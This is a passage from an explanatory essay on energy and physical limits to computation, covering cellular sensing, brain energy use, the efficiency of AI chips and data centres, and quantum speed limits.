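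The AI weather models seem to learn the average effect of small structures without the rapid error growth that comes from tracking each one. This abstraction saves computation and extends how far ahead they can usefully forecast. Because the models don't track the fine details, their long forecasts are weak evidence about how far ahead those details are predictable in the real atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim have since cast doubt on their own conclusion. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), they left the initial conditions unchanged and tuned a small correction to GraphCast for each forecast. The correction had about 90,000 adjustable numbers, and it again cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. A large improvement therefore doesn't show whether the initial conditions or the model had been wrong.

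They then tuned both together, but accepted a change to the initial conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. On their own, the accepted changes cut GraphCast's error by 31 per cent, down from 79 per cent without this check, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, up from 14 per cent. Some of the correction therefore seems to be genuine, but much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they can't tell where real predictability ends and overfitting to the known weather begins, so the 30-day claim remains open and the two-week limit unconfirmed.

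## Does energy limit how much cells and brains compute?

Cells and brains are a good place to look for energy limits on computation, because living things have to find their own energy and natural selection has had billions of years to cut waste. Some of the smallest parts of cells and brains also come much closer to the Landauer bound than conventional chips do.

### Building a protein

A ribosome makes proteins by moving along a strand of RNA and joining amino acids in the matching order. There are 20 kinds of amino acid. If all are equally common in the surrounding fluid, choosing the right one removes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of entropy, which takes at least 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

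*The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares this minimum with the energy the ribosome uses. Adding one amino acid takes four molecules of ATP, the chemical that supplies most of a cell's energy. Each molecule provides about 7.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the total is about 26 times the minimum. Copying one letter of DNA takes 12 molecules of ATP, about 165 times the minimum for that step.

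Wolpert and colleagues describe ribosomes as working within an order of magnitude of the bound, which is slightly generous. If every amino acid in the pool counts as a distinct object, the minimum is 1.6 times higher and the ratio falls to 16. Even that minimum leaves out the entropy that amino acids lose when they join a chain. The ATP is also used for more than selecting the right amino acid. Two of the four molecules attach the amino acid to its carrier and two join it to the chain, which would take energy even if there were only one kind of amino acid. Kempes and colleagues concede that most chemical processes able to do this job might be about as efficient, so the figure doesn't prove that evolution favoured efficient computation.

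Whole cells can be much less energy-efficient than their ribosomes, because proteins wear out. In the smallest bacteria, most of the ribosomes' work goes into replacing damaged proteins, so each amino acid that contributes to a new cell takes more than ten times as much energy as in the largest bacteria, which are nearly as efficient as the ribosome itself.

### A hundredth of a bit per second

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, finds food by alternating between straight runs, which last about a second, and tumbles, which point it in a random new direction. As it swims, receptors on its surface detect food molecules. If the concentration is rising, the cell tends to wait longer before it tumbles, so over many runs it drifts towards the food.

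Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information the cell uses to navigate chemical gradients. They tracked swimming cells and, in other cells held still, recorded how an enzyme attached to the receptors responded to small changes in concentration and how much its activity fluctuated when the concentration was constant. In gentle gradients, where the concentration varies over millimetres to centimetres, the cells acquired only about 0.01 bits of information per second about whether the concentration was rising or falling.

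A cell would need about one bit of information per second to know on every run whether it was heading the right way, but it can make progress with much less by slightly biasing the length of its runs. Mattingly and colleagues proved that the highest possible drift speed grows with the square root of the information rate. At 0.01 bits per second, a cell could climb the gradient at about 6 per cent of its swimming speed. Real cells climbed at about 66 per cent of the highest speed possible with the information they had.

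At the Landauer bound, one molecule of ATP would provide enough energy to erase about 28 bits, or 46 minutes' worth of this information. A growing bacterium uses millions of ATP molecules every second, so the bound places no noticeable limit on how much information *E. coli* can acquire.

The cell also receives far more information than it uses. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense their surroundings almost as well as the random arrival of molecules permits. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) found that in shallow gradients *E. coli* encodes only about a hundredth of the useful information in those arrivals. The share rises to about a tenth in steeper gradients, mainly because even a poor sensor does fairly well there. An earlier study had put a marine bacterium within a factor of about six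 of the limit. Mattingly and colleagues argue that the study assumed too short an averaging time, and that the bacterium is about 90 times further from the limit than estimated.

By the square-root rule, a hundred times as much information might let *E. coli* climb a very shallow gradient up to ten times as fast. Erasing that information at the bound would take only one ATP molecule every 28 seconds, so something other than that energy must be limiting the cell. The cell has to handle a huge range of concentrations, and it packs receptors for several kinds of food into the same array, which weakens its response to each. It may also do well enough already, since bacteria that migrate together create steep gradients. Or a better sensor might use more energy than it is worth. Mattingly and colleagues suggest measuring many individual cells and mutants. If some came much closer to the limit,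 energy demands or competing tasks would be a better explanation than a fixed limit in the cell's sensing machinery.

### The upkeep of a sensor

Mehta and Schwab (2012), in *The Energetic Costs of Cellular Computation*, used calculations to explain why a better sensor would need more energy in a common type of bacterial circuit. A receptor is on while a food molecule is attached to it and off otherwise. When it is on, it adds chemical tags to copies of a protein inside the cell, and the tags come off again at a steady rate. The number of tagged proteins records the food concentration, averaged over roughly the time a tag lasts.

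A cell estimates the concentration more accurately when it averages over a longer time. By Berg and Purcell's formula, the squared relative error after N molecules have attached is 2/N, so a cell needs about 200 attachments to estimate the concentration to within 10 per cent, and 20,000 to within one per cent.

The circuit uses no energy only if the receptor tags proteins equally fast when it is on and when it is off, but then the number of tags carries no information about the food. In this circuit, getting any information about the food takes energy, and getting more information takes more energy. If the tags last longer, the circuit uses less power because it erases its memory less often, but each measurement takes longer and uses more energy in total. Mehta and Schwab suggest that this matters most for bacterial spores, which can lie dormant for years but still have to detect when conditions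 improve.

Their result doesn't apply to every sensor. A circuit in thermal equilibrium, which uses no fuel, can also average the signal from its receptors. But reducing the noise from the receptors increases the noise in the rest of the circuit, so the circuit's accuracy depends on how many receptors it has. A cell can thus save fuel by having more receptors, though building them also takes energy.

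According to *Fundamental Limits to Cellular Sensing* (2015), fuel-driven circuits that copy a receptor's state into other molecules can never reach the Landauer bound, whatever their reaction rates. This is because a cell's fuel drives the reactions with a constant force, whereas reaching the bound requires changing the force gradually.

*E. coli* also has to adapt its sensor to each new concentration, or a strong signal would prevent it from detecting further changes. In 2012 Ganhui Lan, Yuhai Tu and colleagues showed that the power this takes grows in proportion to the speed of adaptation, but only with the logarithm of its accuracy. They then found that cells running low on energy in a medium with few nutrients adapted more slowly but just as accurately.

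Most of a sensor's energy goes into keeping it ready to respond. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* models the response of *E. coli* to a sudden change in concentration. Responding and adapting to the change takes about a tenth of the energy needed to maintain the sensing apparatus over the same period, and the cell gets less than one bit of information.

### Twenty watts

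The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer bound is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

This is an upper limit, and we can infer little from it about how much the brain really computes. Notes from a conversation between Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the physicist Jared Kaplan compare such a calculation to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. Kaplan thought that most of the brain's computation is probably visible as information passing between synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other.

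The brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and a signal reaches each about once a second, give or take a factor of ten. Dividing the brain's 20 watts among 10¹⁴ events per second gives 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per event, nearly 70 million times the Landauer bound. If each event required the brain to erase ten bits, the minimum power would be about three microwatts. Kempes and colleagues cite a range of 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the bound for synapses. William Levy and Victoria Calvert, in a 2021 energy audit of the human cortex, found that neurons are about 10⁸ times less efficient than physics allows.

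In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used measurements from rodents to estimate where the brain's energy goes. A neuron keeps sodium and potassium ions at different concentrations inside and outside its membrane. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. During a spike, ions rush through the membrane, and the cell has to pump them back. Signals arriving at synapses let in more ions, which the receiving neuron must also remove. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that spikes account for 47 per cent of the energy used for signalling and the receiving side of synapses for 34 per cent. A later revision reduced the share for spikes to about a fifth and raised the share for synapses to about half, because spikes in mammals waste fewer ions than spikes in squid nerves, which the first estimate had relied on.

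Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that a single spike in the human cortex, including its effects on other neurons, uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. That energy is about 60 billion times the Landauer bound. With the energy available, the average neuron can fire only about 0.16 times a second. If an active neuron fires 20 times a second, fewer than one neuron in a hundred can be active at once. The brain therefore has to represent a scene or a plan using codes in which only a small fraction of neurons are active at a time.

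In their audit, Levy and Calvert counted combining a neuron's inputs as computation, and sending spikes and releasing chemical signals as communication. They estimated that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. Like a chip, the cortex seems to use much more energy moving information than combining it.

### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

Some writers on artificial intelligence care about this gap because it affects how far machines could surpass the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, estimated that the brain uses about a million times as much energy as the thermodynamic limit requires. *Brain Efficiency*, a post by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong, argues against this and concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of its energy limit, given its size.

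Cannell's argument starts from how much energy a bit needs to be reliable. The Landauer bound at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts (an electronvolt is a small unit of energy that physicists use for single electrons). With that little energy, he says, a bit is almost as likely to be wrong as right. He puts the energy needed at 0.1 electronvolts for a bit that fails one time in a hundred and about one electronvolt for a very reliable one.

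He then treats a wire, or the long fibre of a neuron, as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which dissipates this energy whenever a bit passes. On this model, sending a bit one millimetre takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is similar to the energy used in real chips. He estimates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

The synapses need about the same amount of power again. Cannell treats each synaptic event as a multiplication carried out by a flow of charged particles. Random noise in the flow limits the precision of the multiplication, and eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. Together these minimums come to between 0.2 and 2 watts, while he estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts.

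A commenter who writes as DaemonicSigil disputed each of these steps in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A machine can recover most of the energy it uses to make a bit reliable, as an ideal adiabatic circuit would. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally need not dissipate more than about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with around 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit also requires no minimum energy, as Landauer had argued too. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

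Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which dissipate all the energy of each bit, and that the brain is one of these. He agreed that he should have said so more consistently. This is a large concession, because it means the limit applies only to one family of designs, not to every computer that physics allows.

The narrower claim has problems too. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a reader impressed by the argument offered money for a technical review. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected to modelling a wire as a row of segments. If the voltage at one end of a short wire changes gradually, the voltage along the whole wire changes with it. No segment holds an old bit that its neighbour has to overwrite, so there is no reason to count energy separately for each segment.

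Another winner, spxtr, gave a counterexample. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal at five gigahertz loses about 0.9 watts as heat. Its theoretical capacity is 160 billion bits per second, so it loses roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The cable is nearly three centimetres thick, too thick to use in a brain, but it shows that the energy used by thin wires depends on how they are engineered. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical and judged the wire model probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

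One of those trade-offs is between speed and energy. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, roughly a millionth of the speed of a chip's clock. Cannell calculates that a brain made of similar parts but running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts. Power rises in proportion to speed if the energy per signal stays the same, so a brain limited to 20 watts can have many slow connections or far fewer fast ones.

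Physicists outside the forum also doubt that the brain is near the Landauer bound. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel considers the brain very unlikely to be that efficient and mentions that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert reasons that an organ that uses so much energy has presumably been under strong pressure to become efficient. Both can be right, because evolution may have made neurons about as efficient as watery cells with leaky membranes can be and still have left their energy use tens of millions of times above the bound.

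### What hungry animals give up

If the energy neurons use matters to an animal, hunger should change how its brain works. Zahid Padamsey, Nathalie Rochefort and colleagues tested this in 2022 by feeding mice less for several weeks and then recording from neurons in the visual cortex. The currents through the synapses became weaker, which reduced the energy used there by 29 per cent. The neurons compensated by becoming easier to excite, so they fired as often as before.

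But they also became noisier. Each neuron in this part of the brain responds best to edges at a certain angle, and in the hungry mice the range of angles that excited a neuron was 32 per cent wider. The mice could still tell very different patterns apart, but did worse when the angles were similar. The hungry mice also had less leptin, a hormone whose level reflects how much fat the body has stored. When the researchers gave them leptin, the precision returned, even though they were still being underfed. The loss of precision therefore seems to be a regulated way of saving energy rather than simply damage from starvation.

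The mice lost precision while their neurons kept firing at the same rate, whereas Lan's starved bacteria stayed accurate but became slower. Which ability an animal or cell loses first seems to depend on how the parts that do its computing use energy.

In 2013 Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat found that starving fruit flies stop forming one kind of long-term memory, which requires them to make new proteins. The flies died sooner when the researchers forced them to keep forming it. A memory trace contains very little information, and erasing it at the Landauer bound would take almost no energy. Most of the energy goes to the cellular machinery that stores it.

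Over evolutionary time, food also seems to affect brain size. Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than the complexity of a species' social life. For a given body size, fruit eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf eaters. One explanation is that fruit provides the energy for a larger brain. Another is that finding ripe fruit takes more memory and planning than finding leaves, so eating fruit would favour larger brains as well as help to fuel them. It is hard to separate these explanations by comparing species.

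Breeding experiments give more direct evidence of a trade-off. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for either large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the large-brained fish had brains about nine per cent bigger than those of the small-brained fish. The large-brained females did better on a test of learning, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Their larger brains probably left less tissue and energy for other organs and for breeding, even though the fish had plenty of food.

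### What hard thinking adds

Concentrating apparently takes little more energy than resting. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports on a review by Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues. They concluded that the brain uses only about 5 per cent more energy during demanding, goal-directed tasks than at rest.

Five per cent of 20 watts is one watt, so an hour of hard thinking takes about 3,600 extra joules, a little more than a blueberry contains. Keeping the brain alive and ready for a day takes 1.7 million joules, or nearly 600 blueberries. The extra energy hardly matters to a person deciding whether to consider one more option. The time usually matters more, as it did for the online chess players.

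The small increase of 5 per cent doesn't show that cognition as a whole uses little energy. A brain at rest is still regulating the body, daydreaming and making plans, so comparing a task with rest subtracts much of the brain's thinking. The increase may also be small because the brain is already close to its energy limit and can't raise its power much. If the energy supply allows only about one cortical neuron in a hundred to be active at once, then concentrating must largely mean moving activity from one group of neurons to another.

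The evidence from hunger and the evidence from concentration are therefore consistent. Most of the energy an animal uses for cognition goes, in advance, to growing a brain and keeping its neurons charged, whether or not the animal is solving a problem. The sensor of *E. coli* works the same way on a far smaller scale. Food limits the size of the brain and the precision of its signals, which in turn limit how detailed a world model the animal can keep and how many possible futures it can compare in the time it has.

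The Landauer bound has almost no part in this. If erasing bits took no energy and neurons otherwise stayed the same, a human brain that erased ten bits per synaptic event would save three microwatts, or the energy in one blueberry about every thirty years. If neurons used half the energy to send the same signals, the brain would save the energy in nearly 300 blueberries a day.

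## How far are today's AI systems from the floor, and does energy limit them?

AI systems do most of their computing on chips that multiply and add numbers in bulk. Manufacturers publish how many of these operations a chip can perform per second and how much power it draws, so the energy per operation is easier to calculate for a chip than for a synapse. Comparing that energy with the Landauer bound is harder, because the bound applies to erased bits and nobody publishes how many bits a chip erases.

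### Energy per operation

Rubin, NVIDIA's newest AI chip, reached full production in 2026. NVIDIA's specifications put 40,000 of these chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, where together they can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 25 million times the Landauer bound at 300 kelvin. On the more precise 16-bit numbers, the same data centre is nearly nine times slower, and each operation takes about 220 million times the bound. (NVIDIA also advertises a rate of 2 × 10²¹, but this counts operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero.)

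Real programs use more energy than this for each useful operation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that clusters reach only 45 to 55 per cent of their theoretical speed. The specifications also depend on most racks drawing less than their maximum power. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 chips at 227 kilowatts, so 40,000 chips at maximum power would need 126 megawatts. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, NVIDIA had promised to submit verifiable results to an independent benchmark by the third quarter of 2026.

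Converting operations to erased bits requires deciding what each operation erases. Sharma (2026) compares operations with bit erasures in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* but warns that they are not strictly comparable. In principle, much of the arithmetic in an AI model need not erase anything. The basic step multiplies an input by a weight, one of the numbers the model learned in training, and adds the product to a running total. As long as the chip still has the input and the weight, it could undo the addition by subtracting the product, apart from rounding. But real chips send signals through a chain of gates for each multiplication and overwrite all of those signals during the next one.

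*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many transistors must switch for one 4-bit operation. A simple multiplier has about 300 transistors, so if a tenth of them switch each time, the minimum is 30. Control circuits and other overheads could raise the number to 3,000. The last two rows of the table treat every switch as one erased bit.

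| Bits erased per 4-bit operation | Reason for the number | Energy per erased bit, as a multiple of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | simplest assumption | 25 million |
| 4 | the chip discards both inputs of each multiplication, which counts as two operations with its addition | 6 million |
| 30 | fewest transistor switches | 830,000 |
| 3,000 | most transistor switches | 8,300 |

The last row probably counts too many bits, because a transistor often just passes on a signal that another part of the chip still holds. So the newest chips use at least several thousand times the bound for each bit they erase, and perhaps several million times. The billion times the bound used for the robots and planners in earlier examples is too high for arithmetic on these chips, but about right for fetching data. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes around 5 × 10⁻¹²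 joules, or 1.7 billion times the bound.

The number of bits each operation is assumed to erase matters just as much for a whole task. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 10²⁶ operations for training a recent leading model. If each operation erased one bit, training at the Landauer bound would take 290 kilojoules, about the energy in a hundred blueberries. If each erased 3,000 bits, it would take 240 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an average American home for about eight days. Real training uses far more than either. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of 310 million kilowatt-hours for training Grok 4, a large model that xAI released in 2025.

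*Photons = Tokens* estimates a far larger gap, a factor of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the paper's mid-range estimate is 1.8 joules per token. A gap that large implies a minimum of only about 6 to 60 erased bits per token, roughly the information in the token itself. This minimum is a task floor. It leaves out the roughly 10¹² operations behind each token because an ideal reversible computer could perform them without erasing anything. The gap therefore includes energy that better conventional chips could never save.

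### How much better could conventional chips get?

Ho and colleagues also estimated the least energy that a conventional chip could use. By "conventional" they mean a digital chip that turns nearly all the energy of each switched transistor and charged wire into heat. For the transistors, they multiplied the number of switches by between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound, because a switch that used less would be unreliable. For the wires, they assumed that every switch charges at least one wire between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, at between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts in today's chips. Leakage was negligible in most cases.

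They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, so each operation would still use about 74,000 times the Landauer bound. The wires usually used more of this energy than the transistors did. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way.

Ho and colleagues concluded that there was an even chance of progress stopping after another 207-fold gain in energy efficiency over the H100, then NVIDIA's leading chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives Rubin a power rating of 2.3 kilowatts, which works out at 1.7 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16-bit precision, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. This leaves room for a 170-fold gain. The remaining gain is larger at 4-bit precision, at 310-fold, because Ho and colleagues assume that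 a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, whereas on Rubin it takes only about nine times as much.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years. At that rate, a 170- to 310-fold gain would take 15 to 17 years. But 16-bit efficiency rose by only about a quarter from the 2022 H100 to Rubin, and Meta's MTIA chip had already reached 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule by 2024. Sharma also notes that Rubin isn't clearly more efficient, chip for chip, than the generation before it, because its power rating roughly doubled. Most of the recent progress seems to have come from using fewer bits per number, which can't continue for long because a number needs at least one bit.

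*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for new hardware. Rubin is already in this range, using 71 femtojoules per operation at its peak rate on 4-bit numbers. Even the bottom of the range is about 350,000 times the Landauer bound.

### Computing with noise

Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to reversible chips or to computers that use thermal noise instead of suppressing it. In July 2026, researchers from the start-up Extropic and MIT presented a design for a thermodynamic computer, which uses noise in this way. It is in the same family as the circuits Wolpert and colleagues recommend for programs that need random numbers. The team claims it could make certain AI computations up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient, according to IO+'s *New computer architecture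 aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026).

The researchers have described the architecture and run simulations, but a commercial chip seems to be years away. Extropic's researchers and Isaac Chuang of MIT released a preprint in October 2025 that contains the same figure. In the preprint, the figure comes from an analysis of a proposed machine that would match GPUs, the type of chip that includes Rubin, on a simple image benchmark. The machine would run a kind of model designed to suit it, so the comparison is between two ways of doing one small task, not between two chips performing the same operations. It is weak evidence about large language models, which spend most of their energy multiplying numbers and moving them around.

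The benefit would also shrink if only part of a system could use the new hardware. If the parts that now use half of a system's energy became 10,000 times more efficient, the system's total energy use would fall by just under half.

The physics does not rule out a gain of this size. Rubin's energy per operation is 25 million times the bound for one erased bit, so a machine that used one ten-thousandth as much would still be 2,500 times above the bound. However, other unconventional chips have saved much less energy in working hardware than in simulation. In simulations, reversible circuits save over 99 per cent of their energy, while Vaire's first chip recovered at most 44 per cent.

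### Energy per answer

Companies publish little about how much energy their models use, but estimates for simple questions agree fairly well. Our World in Data collects several of them. Google calculated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules, enough to run a human brain for 43 seconds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query without explaining the number, and Epoch AI estimated about 0.3. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

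A typical chat exchange contains around a thousand tokens, so these figures correspond to roughly one or two joules per token. Longer inputs take much more energy. Epoch AI estimated 2.5 watt-hours for a query with 7,500 words of input and 40 watt-hours for one with 75,000. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2026 that a standard request to an AI agent takes 1.1 watt-hours and one that involves reasoning takes about 50. Those two figures cover only the GPUs, not cooling or the rest of the data centre. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that an efficiency figure means little unless readers know which parts of the system it includes.

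The most detailed account of longer runs is Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather examined eight weeks of his own heavy use of Claude Code, an agent that plans, writes and runs programs. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. He took the token counts from the program's logs but estimated the energy. Three published methods gave totals between roughly 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours, and his best estimate was 170.

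That comes to about 150 watt-hours per prompt, which is about 600 times what a median chat prompt uses and enough to run a human brain for seven and a half hours. His median session used about 600 watt-hours. Other estimates for an agent session include 41 and 459 watt-hours, so his work was probably at the demanding end.

Very little of this energy went into the text he saw, which made up about 0.4 per cent of the tokens. At each step, the model went back over everything it had read and done so far. It could reload its earlier calculations, which takes much less energy than repeating them, but these reloaded tokens made up 96 per cent of all the tokens. Reloading a number erases little information. The energy goes mainly into moving the number, and reading a single bit from a separate memory chip takes about 30 times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation.

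The Landauer minimum for such a prompt is tiny under any of the assumptions in the table. At 1.8 joules and 10¹² operations per token, an operation takes 1.8 × 10⁻¹² joules in practice, so the prompt's 540 kilojoules would be enough for 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. If each operation erased 3,000 bits, the minimum would be under three joules.

Software can reduce the energy per answer faster than chips do. Hausfather notes Google's report that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in one year through better models, software and hardware. Chips that improve by 40 per cent a year can explain only a small part of that drop. Yet total energy use kept rising because people asked for more and longer answers.

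### What more computation buys

A long run is worth its energy only if it produces better answers. Mathematics is a useful field for testing this because a computer can verify a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. The AI system has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a program check every step.

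Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. The full Astra run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems, for a total of over $220,000.

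So spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. The larger budgets helped, since every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. But all the successful attempts together cost less than $5,400. Nearly all the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at the 63 problems that Astra never solved.

The results for individual problems suggest why repetition had such a limited effect. Astra solved two problems on every attempt, with six attempts at one and four at the other. It solved three others in a third to a half of its attempts. For most problems, a few more tries made no difference. Some of the failures may have been bad luck, because a model with a one in ten chance per attempt would fail three times in a row 73 per cent of the time. Epoch AI stresses that the additional attempts did not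 follow a fixed procedure, so they don't show how success grows with computation in general.

A better model may help more than a bigger budget, since the other four models had the same $300 per problem as Astra and solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions were in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI may have succeeded because it used a more capable model, far more computation, or both.

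Energy is a small part of what such attempts cost. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip itself cost $30,000. At the same share, a $300 attempt would use $27 of electricity, or 270 kilowatt-hours. The true amount is probably much lower, since the price also covers buildings, staff and profit. The decision to let the model think longer therefore depends mostly on the cost of renting chips.

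### What limits AI systems now

The world as a whole has enough electricity for today's AI. Our World in Data reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, including 155 terawatt-hours used by centres dedicated to AI. Sharma concludes that today's energy supply could support far more machine computation than people now use.

The difficulty is getting enough power to one place quickly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the total capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. Chip efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.4 a year, so the largest sites now gain more computing capacity from extra power than from more efficient chips.

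Grids cannot easily keep up with this. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) cites an IEA count of over 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid connection worldwide, though this includes power stations and storage as well as large consumers. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 names grid connection delays as one limit on the growth of data centres. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency also listed shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced packaging, the process that joins several chips into one unit. The IEA expects these shortages to last for years, and its forecast of electricity use is lower because of them.

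Epoch AI's researchers think power is less of an obstacle than many people believe. Ostrovsky argues that energy is cheap compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips will find a way to power them. They can build their own gas turbines, for example, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. Data centres could also cut their consumption when demand on the grid is highest. If these cuts amounted to 0.25 per cent of their annual energy use, American grids could have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for them, although the technical problems are considerable.

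These views lead to different forecasts. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if present trends continue, which is far from certain. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest 75 per cent more in 2026. Even if grids and chip factories could keep up, investors would have to keep funding growth on that scale.

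No single shortage seems to be decisive. A company with plenty of money can work around a slow grid connection, but not a shortage of memory chips. Electricity limits how fast AI systems can grow, mainly because power stations, transformers and cables take time to build. The price of energy matters much less, and the Landauer bound doesn't matter at all. If every AI data centre were 310 times as efficient, the computing that took 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would need about 0.1 gigawatts.

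Such a gain might not reduce the demand for power for long. At the recent pace, a site's power doubles every ten months, so it would grow 310-fold in about seven years, matching all the improvement that conventional chips may still have left.

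## Which other physical limits bear on how much an agent can think?

If a computer erased almost no information and wasted almost no energy, its power supply would hardly limit how much it could think. But it would still need matter to store its world model and time to carry out each step. Any heat it released would have to leave through its surface, and signals would take time to cross the computer. Some of these limits already affect ordinary machines, while others would matter only to an agent of astronomical size.

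### Energy sets a top speed

In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann estimated that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. That is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) notes that critics said the derivation misread the uncertainty principle. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a sounder limit of the same kind.

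In quantum mechanics, the state of a system is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. To flip a bit, a computer has to move from one state to another that a measurement could always tell apart from the first. Let pₙ be the probability of energy Eₙ, counted from the lowest energy the system can have, and let xₙ = 2πEₙt/h. At time t the system is fully distinct from its starting state only if Σ pₙ cos xₙ and Σ pₙ sin xₙ are both zero. For any x that is not negative,

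cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Averaging both sides over the energies gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the average energy, and therefore

t ≥ h/4E.

A system that alternates between two states can reach this limit. One that runs through a long series of distinct states, as most computations do, can go only half as fast. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, conclude that adding one joule to a computer can speed it up by at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

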